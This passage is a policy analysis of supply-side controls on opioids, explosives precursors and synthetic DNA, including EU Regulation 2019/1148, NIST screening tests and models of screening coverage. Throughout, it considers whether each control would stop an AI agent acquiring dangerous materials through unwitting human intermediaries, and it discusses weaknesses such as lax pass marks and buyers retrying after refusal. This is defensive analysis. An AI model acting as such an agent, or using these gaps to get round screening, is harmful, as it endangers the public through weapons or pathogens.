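At first, most states let doctors decide whether to check the prescription database. In *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, Buchmueller and Carey (2018) tested whether making these checks compulsory affected opioid use. They used claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, to compare changes in states that introduced a database or a duty to consult it with changes over the same period in states that did not.

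Prescription databases had no measurable effect where doctors could choose whether to consult them. Where doctors had to consult them, the share of patients who obtained opioids from five or more prescribers fell by about 8 per cent, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15 per cent. The effects were larger where doctors had a broad duty to check than where they had to check only if they were suspicious. This suggests that routine checks find cases that professionals would miss if they relied on intuition, which is useful for other kinds of control.

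It is less clear whether the databases saved lives. *Association Between Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Nonfatal and Fatal Drug Overdoses* (Fink et al., 2018) reviewed 17 studies and found only weak evidence that the programmes reduced fatal overdoses. Three of the six studies that examined heroin found that heroin overdoses rose after a programme began. The programmes varied widely in strictness, so an average across them may hide the effect of the strictest. But patients who can no longer get opioids from several doctors don't necessarily stop using them.

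### The reformulation of OxyContin

OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, was one of the most widely misused prescription drugs around 2000. In August 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that was harder to misuse. Patients could still get the medicine with the same prescription. The control changed the drug itself, so it did not require anyone to judge the buyer.

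The change happened everywhere at once, which left researchers without an untouched group of states for comparison. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, used the fact that people in some states had misused OxyContin much more than in others. If the reformulation mattered, it should have changed most in those states. In its simplest form, the comparison is

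$$Y_{st} = a_s + g_t + \beta\,(M_s \times P_t) + e_{st}.$$

$Y_{st}$ is the heroin death rate in state $s$ and year $t$, $a_s$ accounts for permanent differences between states, and $g_t$ accounts for national changes in each year. $M_s$ is the state's rate of OxyContin misuse before 2010, $P_t$ is 1 after the reformulation and 0 before it, and $e_{st}$ is random variation. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how much more the heroin death rate rose after 2010 in states where misuse had been higher.

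Misuse of OxyContin fell most in the states where it had been most common, but heroin deaths also rose most in those states. Alpert and colleagues estimate that OxyContin's reformulation accounts for up to 80 per cent of the threefold rise in heroin deaths after 2010.

*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) looked for the month in which each trend changed. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. Heroin deaths rose more in places where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. Combined deaths from heroin and prescription opioids did not fall, because each death that the reformulated tablet prevented was matched by a death from heroin.

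Neither study is a randomised experiment. Heroin networks had been expanding for a decade, and states with much OxyContin misuse may have been more vulnerable to them for other reasons. A presidential commission, quoted by the inspector general, still treated the link as a hypothesis in 2017. But the two studies use different methods and support the same conclusion, and it is hard to think of another national event that would explain both the month of the change and where it happened. As with methamphetamine, success against one source pushed users towards another, which in this case was deadlier.

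The reformulation may still have protected people who had not yet started misusing opioids. It mainly harmed people who were already dependent, but a tablet that is harder to misuse may reduce the number of new users for as long as it is sold. Studies that follow deaths for a few years after 2010 would therefore measure the harm much better than this benefit.

Later restrictions had a similar limit. The Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019) reports that opioid prescriptions fell by more than 36 per cent between January 2017 and August 2019. Yet deaths involving opioids rose by 67 per cent between 2017 and 2023, mostly because of illegal fentanyl. Deaths might have risen even more if prescribing had stayed high, but reducing the lawful supply did not stop them from rising once a cheap illegal supply was established.

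### Online pharmacies

So far, patients have usually had to visit a doctor and a pharmacy to get controlled medicines. In the early 2000s, websites began to sell these medicines to people no doctor had examined. Congress responded with the Ryan Haight Act of 2008, named after a teenager who died after taking painkillers he had bought online. The act generally requires prescribers to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing controlled medicines over the internet, and it requires online pharmacies to register with the DEA specifically for online sales.

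DEA officials credited the law and a series of prosecutions with shutting down most U.S.-based sellers. No controlled study confirms this, and part of the trade seems to have moved to pain clinics, where customers did see a doctor.

Sellers abroad have been harder to reach, and registration cannot stop those that don't intend to register. The US Government Accountability Office's *Internet Pharmacies* (2013) found that most illegal online pharmacies operated from other countries, often with their operations spread across several places, which made investigations slow and prosecutions difficult. Regulators have also warned repeatedly that these pharmacies' products may be counterfeit or contain the wrong drug.

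Payments may offer a better chokepoint. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko et al., 2011) traced the businesses behind spam advertising for medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and software. Its test purchases showed that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95 per cent of the advertised products. Persuading a few banks to drop these customers is far easier than closing thousands of websites. But the study is old, most of the medicines in it were not opioids, and cryptocurrency may since have made payments harder to block.

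### Telehealth

During the pandemic, the government suspended the requirement for an in-person examination so that patients could consult doctors by video or telephone. It has extended the suspension several times, most recently to 31 December 2026. According to PolicyRisk's *DEA Stretches Virtual Controlled Drug Prescriptions to 2026*, the agencies counted about 7 million prescriptions that doctors issued in 2024 without a prior in-person examination, or 16 per cent of the 44.6 million total. They estimated that the latest extension would save patients $18.4 million in its first year.

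Newsroom America (2026) reported on 2 December that DEA had made remote prescribing permanent from 1 January 2027 for practitioners with a special registration. DEA's list of notices did not include the rule that day. If the report is right, DEA will no longer rely on an in-person meeting for these prescriptions and will rely more on controlling who may prescribe.

Telehealth companies can abuse this freedom. In November 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted the founder and the clinical president of one such company of conspiring to distribute stimulants illegally. The case shows that prosecutors can reach a licensed business based in the United States, which is much harder with an anonymous seller abroad. One case can't establish how common such abuse is, or whether the conviction has changed what other companies do.

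Remote prescribing also has benefits that a strict rule would remove. Christopher Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Receipt of Opioid Use Disorder–Related Telehealth Services*, studied Medicare patients who began treatment for opioid addiction. The odds of dying from an overdose were about a third lower for those who received telehealth services. Patients who keep video appointments may be healthier or more determined than others, so telehealth may not explain the whole difference. But the result is reason to doubt that requiring an in-person visit always makes patients safer.

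### Which layer did the work

The best evidence of fewer deaths comes from Florida, where many clinics had been prescribing opioids with little medical justification. Starting in 2010, the state passed stricter laws and DEA carried out the two operations that produced so many suspension orders. According to the inspector general, the operations led to 118 arrests, the surrender of more than 80 registrations and the closure of at least 40 clinics.

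*Opioid Overdose Deaths and Florida's Crackdown on Pill Mills* (Kennedy-Hendricks et al., 2016) compared overdose deaths in Florida with those in North Carolina, which had no such crackdown, and estimated that Florida's crackdown prevented about 1,000 deaths over 34 months. Because the study used only one comparison state, other changes in either state could have affected the estimate. Still, the study measured deaths and not just prescriptions, and its finding resembles the record on methamphetamine, where closing a few important suppliers often achieved more than rules that applied to everyone.

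In Florida, controls worked because the regulator removed prescribers who had stopped acting as a check. Elsewhere, honest prescribers helped when the law required them to consult a database. Distributors are better placed than either to act nationally because three companies supply most American pharmacies, but the effect of their new monitoring on diversion is still unknown. There is even less evidence on pharmacists, because studies rarely separate the effect of a pharmacist's refusal from everything else that happened to the prescription.

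Most of these controls, including thresholds, database searches and suspension orders, work from records and do not depend on meeting the patient. Florida's clinics saw their customers in person, but this did not help because the doctors were willing to prescribe anyway. A meeting is useful only if the professional is looking for a reason to refuse and would lose something by ignoring one.

A prescription has one advantage over most other controls if an AI agent sends an intermediary. In a shop, an unwitting intermediary can answer every question truthfully and still leave with the goods, whereas a doctor asks about the patient's own symptoms, so a healthy person who answers truthfully should not get an opioid. To get one, the intermediary would have to lie about his health to a professional who records his name, and he would then know that something was wrong. The same applies to a video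 consultation, provided that the doctor knows who the patient is and takes the time to ask.

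## The European law on explosives precursors

The chemicals in homemade bombs have too many ordinary uses for a government to make every buyer go through a professional, as patients do for prescription medicines, so the European Union relies on sellers instead. Its *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) combines restrictions on buyers, identity checks, sales records and suspicious-order reports. It replaced a looser 2013 law and has applied since 1 February 2021, according to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019).

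### Two lists of chemicals

The regulation lists chemicals as either restricted or reportable. Private individuals may not buy, import, possess or use restricted chemicals above a set strength unless their country offers a licence and they hold one. Anyone may buy reportable chemicals. Sellers must watch for suspicious purchases of chemicals on either list, including restricted ones below the set strength, and report them to the authorities.

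| Product | Private buyer | Professional user |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted, no licence available | May not buy | May buy after the seller's checks |
| Restricted, licence available | May buy with a licence | May buy after the seller's checks |
| Reportable | May buy | May buy |

How strictly the law treats a chemical depends on the threat it poses, the volume of trade in it, and whether a lower concentration would still work for lawful uses while being much less useful for making bombs. Concentration limits change the product itself, as the reformulation of OxyContin did, and most lawful users can use the weaker version.

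Attackers can change their materials faster than legislators can amend a law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may therefore add a chemical to the reportable list or change a strength limit without a full legislative procedure, and it can act even faster in an emergency. A national government with reasonable grounds may also immediately restrict an unlisted chemical on its own territory, and the Commission then has 60 days to overrule it.

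### Who may buy

A licence moves the decision from the seller to a public authority, which has more time and better information. The authority considers whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker or different product would do, how the applicant will store it, and whether he has a criminal record anywhere in the EU. It must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to doubt his purpose. A licence lasts at most three years, and the authority can revoke it earlier.

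Many governments prefer a simple ban to licensing. The country list in the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) shows that 16 of the 27 member states have a ban and eight license at least some chemicals. It does not specify the system in the other three.

When a private buyer presents a licence, the seller checks it against proof of identity and writes the amount sold on the licence. A business customer must give its representative's identity, its trade, its registration details and the intended use, and the seller judges whether that use fits the trade. For regular customers, one check a year is enough unless an order differs significantly from earlier ones. Sellers keep these details for 18 months, and inspectors and police can ask to see them.

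These checks work only if a shop knows which of its products are restricted or reportable. Suppliers must therefore give this information to the businesses they supply, and shops must be able to show inspectors that their sales staff know it. The regulation suggests putting the information in the barcode.

Two of the law's definitions matter for people who buy on someone else's behalf. "Making available" covers any supply, paid or free, so a licence holder may not give a restricted chemical to an unlicensed neighbour. A "professional user" must need the chemical for his own trade, which excludes anyone who means to pass it on. If an AI agent hired a person to buy a restricted chemical, that person would need a licence in his own name or a business that deals in or uses the product. If he had neither and said so, the seller would have to refuse the sale, whether or not the buyer knew what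 the chemical was for.

For restricted chemicals, the law comes close to the protection a prescription gives. The check depends on who the buyer is, so an intermediary fails it even if he is honest. Reportable chemicals have no such check, and the safeguard is the seller's alertness to suspicious purchases.

### What counts as suspicious

Under the European regulation, a seller who considers a transaction suspicious must report it within 24 hours to a national contact point, which must be reachable day and night. The seller may decide whether to refuse the transaction, but may never supply a restricted chemical to a private buyer without a licence. The American opioid settlement, by contrast, requires distributors to block suspicious orders as well as report them. The European regulation also requires businesses, professional users and licence holders to report significant thefts and losses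 within 24 hours.

The regulation lists five signs of a suspicious customer: he seems unclear about what he will use the chemical for; he is unfamiliar with that use or cannot plausibly explain it; he wants quantities or combinations that are unusual for lawful purposes; he is unwilling to prove his identity or address; or he insists on an unusual method of payment, such as a large amount of cash.

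The first two signs can help sellers spot unwitting intermediaries because they treat a buyer's ignorance as a warning, and a person running an errand for a stranger may well be unable to explain what the chemical does. The signs help less if the stranger has given the buyer a believable reason, so the licensing authority's independent check on need is worth having for the most dangerous products. There seems to be no published measure of how often sellers notice either kind of buyer.

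### Online marketplaces

An online shop has the same duties as a physical one. It must verify the customer's identity and licence, for example by having someone inspect the licence on delivery or, with the customer's consent, by asking the authority that issued it.

A marketplace that hosts other sellers has lighter duties. The regulation treats it as a go-between and does not require it to check buyers itself. It must tell its sellers about their obligations and help them comply, for instance with a tool for verifying licences. It must also have procedures to detect suspicious transactions and report them within 24 hours, as shops must. The regulation does not require marketplaces to monitor everything their users do, and a marketplace with reasonable procedures is not liable for suspicious transactions that those procedures miss.

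This compromise gives part of the detection work to a few large companies, which can see patterns across many sellers. However, sellers, who may be small and inexperienced, are still responsible for checking each customer. The EU is considering a stricter approach for chemicals used to make drugs. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reports that two committees of the European Parliament approved draft rules in November by 85 votes to four. Marketplaces would have to verify that a seller is authorised before its listing goes live. This would keep unauthorised traders off the site, though the check would not cover buyers.

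### What the 2013 law achieved

Before 2013, only three member states had legislation aimed specifically at explosives precursors. The 2013 law, which applied from September 2014, required every member state to restrict the main ones but let each choose between a ban, licences and a register of sales. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) evaluates how this worked up to February 2018.

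The evaluation found that the chemicals had become harder to obtain. Some manufacturers stopped making restricted products, and some retailers stopped selling them even in countries without a ban. Twelve national authorities, 70 per cent of those that sent in assessments, reported a tangible fall in availability to the public. In countries with licences, applications dropped after the first year, and the Commission took this as a sign that private users had found other products. Businesses in the supply chain reported no significant losses.

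Most of this evidence is the opinion of people who run or follow the system. The trade statistics are less clear. Producers' sales of all but one of the restricted chemicals rose in value over the period studied. Industry buys most of these chemicals, so a fall in private purchases could easily go unnoticed in the total, and the rise doesn't refute the officials. But the best support for the claim about availability is still what the authorities said.

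The evaluation also credits the law with better investigations. Member states received more reports of suspicious transactions, thefts and disappearances, and authorities that issued licences knew better who possessed the chemicals and why. In some countries, police cases involving precursors fell significantly. The Commission's most concrete example is from 2015, when a German shop's report of a suspicious purchase helped police stop a planned attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt.

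Compliance was much weaker. The European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2017), a summary of an earlier Commission report, identifies the number of businesses as the authorities' main challenge. Some sellers hardly knew the law existed, and research in one member state found that many retailers did not realise they sold explosives precursors. Manufacturers and shops each thought the other was responsible for labelling. Some governments did not inspect sellers systematically. When the Commission's contractor surveyed 273 businesses for the evaluation, only 24 replied.

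These problems follow from the type of product being controlled. Methamphetamine's main precursors come from a handful of factories, but so many shops sell explosives precursors that the retail trade is hardly a chokepoint. That may be why the 2019 regulation focuses so heavily on passing information down the supply chain.

National practice also varied more than the threat could justify. One country granted 86 per cent of licence applications and another 1 per cent, partly because some authorities approved every request they had no reason to refuse, while others refused every request they had no reason to approve. The 2019 regulation sets out what all authorities must consider but still leaves the decision to them.

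The 2019 regulation fixed several other faults in the old law. The old law did not define professional use, which left shops unsure whom they could serve. The new one defines it and requires a statement of the intended use. The old restrictions on the public applied only to individuals, while the new ones also cover companies with no professional need for a chemical. Registers of sales did not deter attackers who were willing to give their names, so the new law no longer allows registration as an alternative to a ban or a licence.

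That last change usefully corrects the idea that records work regardless of what the buyer knows. A record helps only if somebody reads it in time, and the Commission found that registers did not alert the authorities unless the police received the lists promptly. The new law still requires records but no longer relies on them alone to control access.

Online sales were another main reason for the revision. Trade was moving to the internet, where sellers and marketplaces were often unsure that the law applied to them and filed few reports. In the Commission's public consultation, 77 per cent of respondents were worried about internet sales, mainly because online sellers struggle to identify buyers and recognise suspicious purchases. However, the large online retailers that researchers examined offered almost no restricted products, though the sample was too small to represent the whole market.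 The 2019 regulation made clear that the law applies to online sellers and marketplaces by naming them explicitly.

### Rare attacks and imperfect counts

The Commission called the 2013 law a key factor in preventing terrorist attacks. Its own evaluation reports that attacks involving explosives precursors, and deaths in attacks with explosives, rose significantly after 2013. Both can be true, since there might have been even more attacks without the law, but the evaluation does not show this.

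The impact assessment also makes homemade explosives look more dominant than they were. It attributes the vast majority of terrorist attacks in the EU to them, yet according to its annex, explosives of any kind featured in about 40 per cent of attacks in 2015 and 2016. It counts at least 195 deaths in attacks involving homemade explosives between November 2015 and May 2017. That total includes the Paris attacks of 2015, where the attackers shot most of their victims, whom even a perfect control on chemicals would not have saved.

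Even with accurate figures, bombings are too rare for a simple comparison of years. Suppose that a region has four attacks a year on average and that a law halves the true rate. If attacks are independent of each other, the chance that a year without the law would have seen two or fewer anyway is

$$e^{-4}\left(1 + 4 + \frac{4^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.24.$$

One quiet year is therefore very weak evidence that the law works. Over five years, the expected number of attacks in the region is 20 without the law and ten with it. Without the law, ten or fewer would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred, so five years of data could be enough to detect the law's effect, provided that nothing else changed.

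*ProtectEU* (2026), the European Commission's counter-terrorism agenda, reports that terrorist incidents of all kinds in the EU rose from 57 in 2019 to 120 in 2023, then fell to 58 in 2024. The new regulation took effect during the rise, but a great deal else changed over the same period, so it would be unreasonable to attribute either the rise or the fall to the regulation.

Evaluators therefore count more frequent events, such as reports, refusals and disrupted plots. A rise in reports shows that sellers know about the system and use it, which is useful because an earlier evaluation found that many did not. But it doesn't show whether sellers have become more alert, more people are trying to buy precursors for bad reasons, or nervous shops are reporting harmless customers.

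Most reports will concern harmless people even if sellers are good at spotting dangerous buyers. If one purchase in 100,000 were dangerous, and sellers reported 80 per cent of the dangerous purchases and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, police would have to look into about 1,250 reports for each dangerous buyer they found. This may still be worthwhile if a quick check can dismiss most reports, but doubling the number of reports does not necessarily double a country's protection.

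Refusals are even harder to interpret. A refused customer may have been planning an attack or may have been a gardener who explained his purpose badly. Unless someone follows up the refusal, the evaluator doesn't learn which, or whether the customer got the chemical elsewhere.

Disrupted plots are the most persuasive of the three, because investigators can establish what the buyer intended. In the Frankfurt case, a shop noticed a purchase and reported it, and the police acted, which shows that the mechanism can work from start to finish. The case can't show how often this happens, and the police might have found the plot another way, or it might have failed without them.

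A better measure would be the share of plots known to police that a seller had reported beforehand. If sellers had reported four out of ten, that would suggest a sensitivity of about 40 per cent. The estimate would probably be too high, because police are more likely to discover a plot if a seller reports it. Authorities could also send trained buyers to shops and count how many sellers carried out the required checks. This would test compliance directly, without waiting for an attack, but it could not show how many attackers the checks deter.

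The Commission admitted many of these difficulties. Data on misuse were scarce and often classified, some governments had only recently put the 2013 law into effect, and accurate statistics on licences and suspicious transactions were rarely available. In 2020 it adopted a programme that sets out what data to collect on the new regulation and how often, so the next evaluation should have better data.

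### The review in 2026

That evaluation is under way, together with an assessment of possible changes. Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that follows EU legislation, traces the process to a call for evidence in July 2024. The Commission said then that it wanted to correct the shortcomings the evaluation identified and might extend the law beyond explosives precursors to other high-risk chemicals that attackers could misuse.

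A public consultation ran from 31 March to 23 June 2025. According to the European Commission's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, it covered the regulation's effectiveness, costs, benefits and impact on fundamental rights. The impact on rights matters because the law makes sellers collect personal details and pass some of them to the police, including those of customers who turn out to be harmless.

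In its *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025), the European Commission promised a legislative proposal in 2026. Regulation 2019/1148 required an evaluation by 2 February 2026, but on 26 February the Commission's counter-terrorism agenda still described the review as in progress. Neither the finished evaluation nor a proposal appears to have been public by early December. The 2019 rules remain in force, and the best official evidence on whether this kind of control works still concerns the law they replaced.

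### The United States and the Palm Springs bombing

American federal policy has focused more on the places that store dangerous chemicals than on the people who buy them. From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required high-risk sites to secure their stocks and check staff and visitors with access against the government's terrorist watch list. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, so the Department of Homeland Security could no longer enforce it.

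Rules for facilities guard mainly against theft and sabotage, while the European law guards mainly against purchases, so one cannot replace the other. The lapse of the American programme is also a poor test of whether it worked, because attacks on chemical sites are so rare that several years would be likely to pass without one whether or not the programme was in force.

Five years before the lapse, the National Academies' 2018 report called for more attention to retail sales. The committee compared a ban on sales to private buyers, a licence, a register of sales and voluntary measures, but did not choose between them. It asked Homeland Security for a fuller analysis of the costs and benefits, and recommended more federal support for voluntary efforts by businesses. Europe's experience counts against relying on a register alone, and suggests that even a ban needs regular inspections and well-informed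 shops.

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus detonated a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring several others. In June, federal prosecutors filed a criminal complaint against another man, Daniel Park, alleging that Bartkus had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives and that Park had supplied him with materials for making them. Park died in custody later that month, so no jury will test the allegations against him.

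A human led this plot. The complaint does not allege that the chat program proposed the attack, recruited Park or bought anything. It also does not describe Park as an unwitting intermediary, since prosecutors charged him with supporting terrorism. The case is therefore evidence about people who use AI for information, not about AI agents that act through people.

The Commission's 2026 agenda warns that terrorists abuse generative AI to create instruction manuals. If AI systems make such knowledge easier to get, obtaining the materials becomes a larger share of the remaining difficulty, and controls at the point of sale become more valuable. Under the European regulation, it is illegal to supply a restricted chemical to an unlicensed private person, even for free. But a penalty is unlikely to deter a supplier who shares the attacker's aims, so the check at the point of sale has to stop him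 when he buys the chemical.

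## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Makers of synthetic DNA have long sold to customers they never meet, unlike the shops that sell explosives precursors. A laboratory sends a company the genetic sequence it wants, and the company builds the molecule chemically and ships it. Scientists use these molecules to develop vaccines and gene therapies and to study how genes work. But a few orders could help someone recreate a dangerous virus or make a toxin, so many companies screen orders.

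*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, compares synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points at which someone could interrupt a biological attack, and ranks none of them higher. Almost every way to engineer a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and an order for a particular sequence reveals far more about its purpose than an order for ordinary laboratory equipment. About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, many more than the handful of factories that make methamphetamine's main precursors but far fewer than the shops that sell explosives precursors. The paper's writers work at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, so they have a stake in this ranking.

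IFP knows of no one who has built a bioweapon from synthetic DNA, so researchers have to judge screening by testing it.

### The sequence and the customer

In the sequence check, software compares the customer's order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA or RNA that scientists link to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A company can run the software itself or send its orders to an outside screener.

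To verify a customer, staff confirm the buyer's identity and employer, search sanctions lists, and look for publications or patents that would explain the order. According to Stewart's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, most providers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members commit to screening both sequences and customers.

Neither check depends much on what the buyer knows, because the seller can examine the sequence itself and look up the buyer's research record without relying on the buyer's own account. Someone hired online by an AI agent to place an order would normally have no laboratory or publications, so a seller who verified him properly would refuse to supply a sequence of concern. This is a prediction from how the check works, and there seems to be no published test of it with unwitting intermediaries.

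*Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, also recommends that everyone who passes on a sequence of concern after the sale verify the recipient and record the transfer. The European law on explosives precursors has a similar rule, but the American version is only a recommendation.

### What the monthly tests measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run monthly tests of sequence screening since August 2025. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes how they work. A provider receives 1,000 sequences, labels each one "flag" or "no flag", and returns the labels for scoring. Of these, 200 are known positives that the provider should flag and 200 are known negatives that it should not. The other 600 do not count towards the score.

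In the results up to July 2026, the median sensitivity was 0.9675, so a typical provider missed six or seven of the 200 positives. The median accuracy, the share of correct labels, was 0.9788. NIST does not give a false-alarm rate, but the other figures imply one. If accuracy covers only the 400 graded sequences, half of them positive and half negative, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}{2}.$$

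A provider with both median scores would therefore have a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because the two medians may come from different providers.

The pass marks are much stricter about missed sequences than about false alarms. A provider needs a sensitivity above 0.95 but an accuracy above only 0.75. By the same formula, a provider that barely passed both could be flagging about 45 per cent of harmless sequences. It makes sense to treat a missed pathogen as worse than an unnecessary query, but a company that raised so many false alarms would struggle to follow them up.

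These results are good, but providers know that they are being tested, and those that take the test may be more careful than those that do not. The test also measures whether software recognises a sequence of concern, not whether it recognises a dangerous order. If a vaccine researcher orders part of a virus for a legitimate reason, a flag on that order counts as a success for the software even though it is a false alarm for the company.

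NIST also placed twelve real orders for viral reference material, and in nine cases the provider followed up with NIST before supplying the material. Supplying NIST was the right outcome because it is a legitimate customer. The orders show that practice varies between companies, but twelve orders from a government laboratory cannot show how well providers stop dangerous buyers.

In a 2023 test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, most companies that received test orders supplied material that screening should have stopped. Since then, NIST has started its monthly tests, and the US government has decided to verify screening tools instead of relying on suppliers' claims about them. In June 2026, IFP still judged screening across the industry inadequate and called for a legal requirement to screen and for independent audits.

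Developers have also updated screening software after researchers found that AI design tools could disguise some sequences of concern from it. NIST and its partners then used harmless proteins as stand-ins and found that AI-designed versions with the right predicted structure did not necessarily work. More recently, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) warned in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that the growing abilities of AI agents may require further updates. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, is supporting new screening algorithms for this purpose.

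### Why a flag is not enough

As with reports of suspicious chemical purchases, most flags are false alarms when dangerous orders are rare. Consider an invented example in which companies receive 100,000 orders, of which ten are dangerous. The sequence check has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, close to the figures that NIST's medians suggest. It flags nine or ten of the dangerous orders and about 1,000 of the harmless ones. The share of flags that are real is

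$$\frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 99{,}990} = \frac{9.5}{1{,}009.4} \approx \frac{1}{106}.$$

If only one of the 100,000 orders were dangerous, about one flag in 1,050 would be correct. If the false-alarm rate were 45 per cent, which the pass marks could allow, the companies would have to investigate about 45,000 harmless orders.

A company that refused every flagged order would turn away about 105 harmless customers for each dangerous one. It would also cut off many of the scientists who develop vaccines and tests for dangerous diseases, because they need sequences of concern most. A company that shipped flagged orders anyway would gain nothing from screening. Running the same software again would return the same answer, so the company needs a different kind of information, which customer verification provides.

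Suppose, again with invented numbers, that customer verification rejects 90 per cent of the dangerous buyers who reach it and 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Dangerous orders | Harmless orders | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 10 | 99,990 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Flagged by the sequence check | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1 in 106 |
| Rejected after customer verification | 8.6 | 50 | 1 in 7 |

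Staff or police can examine 59 orders far more closely than 1,009. But the second check misses some of the dangerous orders that the first one flags, so the combined sensitivity falls from 95 per cent to about 86 per cent (0.95 × 0.90). Careless verification can therefore lose much of the benefit of good software. The calculation assumes that the two checks make errors independently.

### What customer verification costs

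Verifying a customer costs roughly ten times as much per order as checking the sequence, according to *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), which summarizes research by Acelas, Palya, Flyangolts and colleagues. Their study, *Evaluating AI-Assisted Customer Verification for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* (2026), examined whether AI could do some of the verification.

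Acelas and colleagues created 41 customer profiles, paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern, and gave the same verification tasks to five AI models and to human screeners. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to databases of publications and sanctions, performed best, passing 90 per cent of the checks, against about 80 per cent for the humans. The average cost per customer fell from $14.04 to $1.18, including a person's time to review the AI's report. Gathering the information cost only $0.23, so most of the $1.18 went on human review.

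Access to specialised databases did not always help, because models that had it searched the web less and missed patents and news articles that the databases did not contain. The best model was also the second cheapest. Errors were more common for customers from some countries than from others. The researchers recommend that a person make the final decision to ship or reject an order.

The ten-point lead over human screeners is uncertain because it rests on only 41 profiles, but the cost saving is so large that a bigger study would probably find it too. In the invented example, fully verifying all 100,000 orders by hand would cost about $1.4 million, assuming that each came from a different customer. Verifying only the 1,009 flagged orders would cost about $14,000 by hand or $1,200 with AI. This is a strong practical reason to check the sequence first, though companies still need basic identity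 details from everyone.

The saving from AI-assisted verification matters most to small firms. IFP puts the price of a typical gene-length order at $70 to $210, so manual verification would add 7 to 20 per cent to the price, while AI-assisted verification would add less than 2 per cent. IFP also suggests that researchers could prove their legitimacy once and use the same credential with other suppliers.

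### How many companies have to screen

IFP and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande modelled a buyer who may try again after a refusal. They found that screening achieves almost nothing if only a small share of companies do it, but that the benefit grows quickly once the share passes 50 to 60 per cent. They consider 80 per cent a sensible target.

A simplified version of the model shows why. Let $c$ be the share of companies that screen, $s$ the chance that their screening catches a dangerous order, and $r$ the chance that a refusal ends the plan, because the police step in or the buyer gives up. If the buyer chooses companies at random, each attempt succeeds with probability $1-cs$ and ends the plan with probability $csr$. Otherwise the buyer tries again. The chance that the buyer eventually succeeds is

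$$\frac{1-cs}{1-cs(1-r)}.$$

With $s$ at 90 per cent and $r$ at 50 per cent, raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent lowers this chance from 95 to 90 per cent. At 80 per cent coverage it is 44 per cent, and it would fall to 30 per cent if nine refusals in ten ended the plan. If refusals had no consequences, $r$ would be zero and the buyer would always succeed in the end unless every company screened perfectly. Reporting is therefore as important as refusing, provided somebody reads the reports, as the DEA's handling of suspicious opioid orders showed.

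IFP argues that partial screening is more useful than it looks because it deters people. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars were protected. The comparison is reasonable for a human buyer who fears arrest, but weaker for an AI agent that acts through other people, because the agent cannot go to prison and an unwitting intermediary does not know there is anything to fear. A user who deliberately gave the agent a harmful goal could still be deterred.

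### From voluntary guidance to the 2024 framework

American rules on DNA screening began with industry. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces them to 2002, when scientists made a virus from synthetic DNA and showed that the technology could be misused. Private developers wrote screening software in the following years, and leading companies formed their consortium in 2009.

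| Date | Step | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | First federal guidance | Nobody; it was voluntary |
| 2023 | Revised federal guidance | Nobody; it was voluntary |
| April 2024 | Framework for screening | Recipients of federal life-science funding |
| May 2025 | Executive order to revise or replace the framework | Federal agencies |
| January 2026 | Cotton-Klobuchar bill | Nobody yet; it would cover companies that sell to US customers |
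| November 2026 | National policy | Recipients of federal life-science funding, in stages |

The 2024 framework was the first attempt to put real pressure on suppliers. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that recipients of federal funding for life-science research could buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework's screening rules. The framework did not regulate those suppliers directly, and it let them vouch for their own screening. IFP credits it with spreading screening in the United States and abroad, but says later tests found that some companies that claimed to screen did not do it well enough.

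On 5 May 2025, an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework. Before the replacement appeared, Epstein and colleagues concluded that the order had left the future of screening uncertain. The new policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

### The open letter of June 2026

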